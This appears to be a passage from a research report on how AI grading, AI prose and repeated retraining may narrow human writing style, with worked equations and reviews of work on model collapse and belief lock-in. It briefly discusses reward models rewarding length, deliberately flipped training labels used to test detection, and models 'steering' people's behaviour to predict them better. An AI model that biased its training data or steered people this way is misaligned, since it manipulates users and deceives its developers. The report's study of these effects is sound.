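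Wu found something similar when he randomly swapped labels in a reward model's training data. As he swapped more labels, the model's scores depended more on length. Accuracy hardly fell at first, dropping by less than one percentage point with 10 percent of the labels swapped, so a developer who watched only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

### Keeping style out of the reward

Developers can correct for a feature that they know about. For length, they can add a term to the usual formula:

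chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B) + w × (length of A − length of B)))

The developer estimates w, the weight on length, together with the scores, then leaves out the length term when training the chatbot, so an answer no longer earns reward just for being long. The same method works for lists, bold text or an early thesis. It can also remove justified preferences, because a longer answer sometimes contains more information.

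Another approach is to look for the labels that cause the problem. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that estimates how each label affects the reward model's performance on a small, balanced set of comparisons. The researchers tested it by changing 6.56 percent of the training labels to favor longer answers, then using the method to look for the altered labels. A developer would still have to know which biases to balance the set against.

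Juzek and Ward's comparison of the two Llama versions finds overused words without anyone having to guess them first, so it should work for new habits such as "rather than" as well as old ones such as "delve". Juzek and Ward suggest hiring more varied raters or rebalancing the data afterwards. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) supports the first suggestion, because it found that different groups of readers consistently value different features of a story.

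Variety among raters helps only if their tastes differ on the trait in question. Raters from 30 countries would not cancel out a preference for stating the thesis early if the same model had graded all the raters' essays at school. Hiring practices can also reduce variety. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected raters who often agreed with one another, and that they agreed 76 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for Anthropic's raters. Selecting for agreement removes careless raters but may also remove careful ones with unusual taste.

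Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters some items twice, and Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest paying bonuses for consistency. Both measures should reduce random clicking, but neither would detect washback. If Ruth learned at school that good writing puts the thesis first, she will pick the same answer both times she sees an item and earn the bonus.

Researchers could test whether taste has changed by reusing old comparisons. Anthropic published a large set in 2022, before most raters had seen much chatbot prose. Wu's participants agreed with its labels only 56 percent of the time, but this doesn't show a change in taste, because they weren't the original raters and worked under different conditions. A better test would give the same pairs to raters who had an LLM grader at school and to similar raters who didn't. If the first group more often chose answers that state their thesis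 early, and schools had adopted the grader at random, AI grading would be the likely reason.

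## Would the loop strengthen itself or settle?

If AI grading changes how students write or what raters like, and the next model is trained on that writing or those ratings, the next grader will start from a different style. The shift could then grow with every generation of models, or slow down and stop. Nobody has followed real writers through several rounds of this loop, so the evidence comes from mathematics, simulations, and experiments in which models are trained on text that earlier models wrote.

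### Models that change their own training data

Suppose a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant may not repay, so the bank charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her less likely to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and sets out a theory of predictions that change what they predict. When the bank trains its next model on recent loans, the data include the effects of the previous model's predictions.

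Predictions can also be self-defeating. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic app that predicts light traffic on a road, so drivers switch to it and make it busy. The decline of "delve" after people began to associate it with ChatGPT may be a similar case.

A model is at a stable point if training on the data that results from its use gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if people don't react too strongly to small changes in the model, and if the measure of error meets some mathematical conditions. Large language models don't meet all of those conditions, so the theorem is only a rough guide to them.

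A stable point isn't necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. With invented numbers, suppose that

chance of heads = 0.7 + 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)

If the forecast is 0.75, the chance of heads is also 0.75, so the forecast is stable. If the forecast is 0.83, the chance of heads is only 0.77. This forecast is too high, but its average squared error is slightly lower because the coin has become more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for when a model does better by changing people's behavior instead of learning about it. A language model would predict human prose better if everyone wrote the same way, so even the most accurate model could be bad for readers.

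### A worked model of the loop

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Let d be how far average human style has shifted from its level before AI. It starts at 0, and each round is one generation of models.

1. Developers train a model on a corpus in which a share a is older text, from before AI, and the rest is recent. The model picks up the corpus's average style, (1 − a)d.
2. Training after pretraining adds a bias b, so the model's style is (1 − a)d + b.
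3. The gap between the model's style and people's is therefore b − ad. Writers close a share w of it, whether because of AI graders, AI assistance or reading AI prose.
4. Readers and detectors that penalize AI style pull writers back by a share r of the shift.

Together, these steps give

next d = d + w(b − ad) − rd

The table shows d when w is 0.1 and b is 1.

| Round | a = 0.5, r = 0 | a = 0.5, r = 0.05 | a = 0, r = 0 |
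|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.85 | 0.99 | 5.00 |
| Long run | 2 | 1 | No limit |

Whenever a or r is above zero, d settles at wb / (wa + r). With no older text and no pull back, d rises by 0.1 every round. The equation puts no limit on that rise, although real prose can't become more formal forever. After five rounds the three cases are still close together, so a few years of data on real writing probably wouldn't be enough to tell which one we are in.

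The model also separates the loop from one-way influence. If developers trained only on older text (a = 1), writers would still drift toward the AI's style and, if nothing pulled them back, settle at 1. If half the training text were recent, they would settle at 2. Human prose could therefore move a long way toward AI style without any loop, and researchers would have to estimate how much further retraining pushed it.

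Removing AI graders from schools would lower w. With no pull back (r = 0), this would slow the shift but not change its long-run size, because w cancels out and leaves b/a. With r at 0.05, halving w would lower the long-run shift from 1 to 0.67. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for real prose. A single number for style would also not show if thesis placement and word choice moved in different directions.

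*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining with an equation of the same form, in which each new result is a constant plus a multiple of the last one. In this report's equation, the constant is wb and the multiple is 1 − wa − r. Hardt proves there is no stable point if the multiple is 1 and the constant isn't zero, which is the case shown in the last column of the table.

His main result is more hopeful. If a click on a video depends 90 percent on how prominently a platform displays it and 10 percent on its quality, suitably controlled retraining will still end up ranking videos by quality, because quality stays the same from round to round while the effects of past rankings fade. But in the worked model, the part that stays the same is b, the taste that raters and developers add every round, so the loop settles on an enlarged version of that taste.

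### Would writers become more alike?

d tracks only the average. Suppose every writer moves a tenth of the way toward one style each round. Each writer's distance from that style shrinks to 90 percent of what it was, so the variance between writers falls to 0.9², or 81 percent, of its previous value. About 35 percent of the original variance is left after five rounds, and about 12 percent after ten. These figures hold even if the target style changes between rounds, as long as every writer moves toward the same one.

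New variety can stop the fall in variance. If new writers, slang and subjects add 5 percent of the original variance each round, variance settles at 0.05/0.19, or about 26 percent of its original level. They would have to add 19 percent each round to keep variance at its original level.

People do supply some variety. Cao and colleagues found that authors' writing drifts more in meaning over the years than models' imitations of it do. But the models' vocabulary drifted more than the authors' did, and giving the models summaries of their own earlier work hardly changed either result. Bentley and colleagues found that the list of most common content words in arXiv abstracts changed faster from 2023 onward. Some of the new words may be ones that chatbots use especially often, which would change the list without making authors write any less alike.

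Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyze a case in which variety shrinks and then stops shrinking. Each writer has a preferred style that keeps pulling her back, so in the long run

her style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

where λ is how strongly she conforms. If λ is 0.3 for everyone, differences between writers shrink to 70 percent and the variance to 49 percent, and they stay there. Retraining the shared model on what people write moves the common style but doesn't reduce the differences any further.

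This mathematical result, which the researchers illustrate with simulated writers, assumes that preferred styles never change. AI grading could weaken that protection by changing them. If Ruth, the invented student, puts her thesis first only for the grade, her own taste still pulls her toward opening with the pool. That pull would disappear if seven years of grading changed her taste.

Thejaswi and colleagues also show that writers may conform more than is good for writers and readers overall. A student who drops an unusual opening gets a higher grade, but her readers bear part of the loss, and she has no reason to take that into account.

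### What model collapse experiments show

The bleakest predictions come from research on model collapse. Many early experiments trained a model, threw away the data, had the model write a new data set and trained the next model on that alone. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that developers don't delete existing data after training a model. They also found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, some of which conflict. In one well-known proof, for example, the variety of the data shrinks toward zero, but the error grows because the average drifts. The worked model treats these two changes separately.

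Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write as many new stories as the original set contained. They then trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. When new stories replaced old ones, each generation got worse at predicting the original stories. When the stories accumulated, later models did as well as the first or better. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment contained no human prose.

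Mathematics for a simpler kind of model explains the difference. If data accumulate, the random errors from round i add only about 1/i² as much to the total error as those from the first round. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, stress that the bound holds even if nobody can tell the original data from the synthetic.

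A shared taste doesn't average out like random errors. If every new batch of text leans the same way by b, the i-th batch moves the average of the whole collection by about b/i. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, the total shift has none either, but it grows slowly, by about 0.7b each time the number of rounds doubles. If the developers in the worked model kept everything and added equal amounts each round, the older share a would keep falling, and d would change more and more slowly but never settle unless r was above zero. Accumulating text therefore protects better against decay than against a steady push toward one style.

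Accumulation may not fully protect rare content either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with models that generate pictures of faces, accumulation kept broad differences such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that experiment, expect real models to lose some rare content but can't tell how much or how quickly. In writing, an essay about a town budget that opens with a story could be the kind of detail that disappears.

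In theory, fresh human text helps. Hardt shows that if a tenth of each round's training data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the distance from human text falls to about 35 percent of its starting value after ten rounds. If developers also keep all the old synthetic text, the same tenth reduces the distance far more slowly, and halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes an analysis in which models got worse once the synthetic data passed a threshold, even though new real data arrived every round.

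These results depend on the assumption that human text is a fixed standard that AI doesn't affect. Washback would undermine that. If students learn the model's style, their unaided essays still count as fresh human data but no longer pull the next model back to how people originally wrote. In the worked model, only the older text does that.

How developers select training text also matters. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned two models for ten generations, each time on text from the previous generation. Their measure of how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping only the 70 percent of text that scored best on tasks such as answering questions from the passage prevented the fall, while keeping a random 70 percent didn't. No people took part, but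 the result suggests that selecting text for whether it gets its meaning across protects this consistency, which selecting for polish might not do.

### Beliefs that people and chatbots pass back and forth

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, look at beliefs instead of style. In their mathematical model, a chatbot learns what its users think and repeats it to them. The users take this as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice, and then the chatbot learns from their increased confidence. The group becomes sure of a wrong answer if

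number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × users' trust in the chatbot > 1

With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough, where 1 means trusting the other side's beliefs as much as one's own. The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small GPT model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. This is evidence about how the model plays people, and real people might argue back more.

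Their evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection that includes about 838,000 chatbot conversations from 167,000 users over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages about morality, politics and religion, and looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched to a new GPT version. On their main measure, variety turned downward at all three switches, but over the whole period it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

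Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. Even if the new versions caused the drops, they could have done so by answering differently, without having learned anything from users. The data would then show a model influencing people but not learning from them, and the loop requires both. The study also measured what people wrote about, not their style.

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model the whole loop using people's thinking ability, the quality of data, and the capability of AI. In their simulations, all three grow, all three level off, or human ability and data quality decline, depending on how much people rely on AI. They describe the model as conceptual and haven't tested it against data.

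The paper claims that the system tips into decline beyond a critical level of reliance. But with the simple rules the researchers use in the simulation, the equations have one stable point for any amount of reliance above zero, and that point moves smoothly as reliance grows. The threshold on their graph is where the change is sharpest. Under these equations, people who cut back a little would regain a little of their ability, whichever side of the threshold they were on.

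A loss of variety could matter even if average quality did not fall. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) extends a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in which people improve their skills by copying whoever does best. If AI makes people more alike, there are fewer unusually good results to copy, and progress slows. This is again theory, and it is mostly about skills and inventions, though writers also learn by copying one another.

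### What could break the loop

Competition between models would help if they pushed writing in different directions. Suppose half of all writers use a model with a bias of 1 and the other half use one with a bias of −1, and both models are trained on everyone's text. With nothing pulling them back, the two groups settle at 1 and −1. The overall average stays at 0, and the groups differ from each other while the writers within each group become more alike.

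Current models may be so similar that a school changing suppliers would see much the same influence on its students' writing. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all shifted the meaning of student essays in the same direction.

Models could become less alike if they learned from different users. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, 90 percent of it from Democrats for one model and 90 percent from Republicans for the other. The models then gave different answers to between 12 and 41 percent of new political questions, depending on the model family. In a smaller test, fully mixing the two groups' feedback cut the disagreement from 32 percent to 4 percent. Style might diverge in the same way if one product attracted novelists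 and another attracted consultants, but nobody tested that, and real audiences are rarely split 90 to 10. A company that pools feedback from all its users would also remove most of the difference.

Changes between model generations could also break the loop. If b alternated between 1 and −1 in the first case of the worked model, d would end up swinging between about 0.05 and −0.05 instead of reaching 2. Favorite words do seem to change this quickly, as the replacement of "delve" by "rather than" suggests. But other habits may last longer, and if every generation puts the thesis first and sums up at the end, the push toward that structure builds up regardless of changes in vocabulary.

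Developers could also train for variety. Halving b would halve the long-run shift in every case that settles. But reducing b to zero wouldn't preserve variety, because writers who all move toward the average style still become more alike. To stay distinct, writers need different targets. In the analysis by Thejaswi and colleagues, personal models that learn partly from each writer's own text can keep writers distinct indefinitely, while personal models that learn only from the whole population offer less protection.

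Making a shared model adapt to each person may be difficult. Törnberg and colleagues trained shared models on feedback that identified each user's party. One model changed its answers to suit the user on roughly a fifth of new questions, and another on only 3 or 4 percent.

Personalization also suits grading poorly, because two students who hand in the same essay should get the same score. Developers could instead train a grader to score equally good essays equally, even when their structures differ. They could have skilled writers make one argument in several ways, ask teachers which versions are equally good, and train the grader until it gives those versions equal scores. Ruth could then open with her brother learning to float and her friend could open with the thesis, without either having a reason to copy the other.
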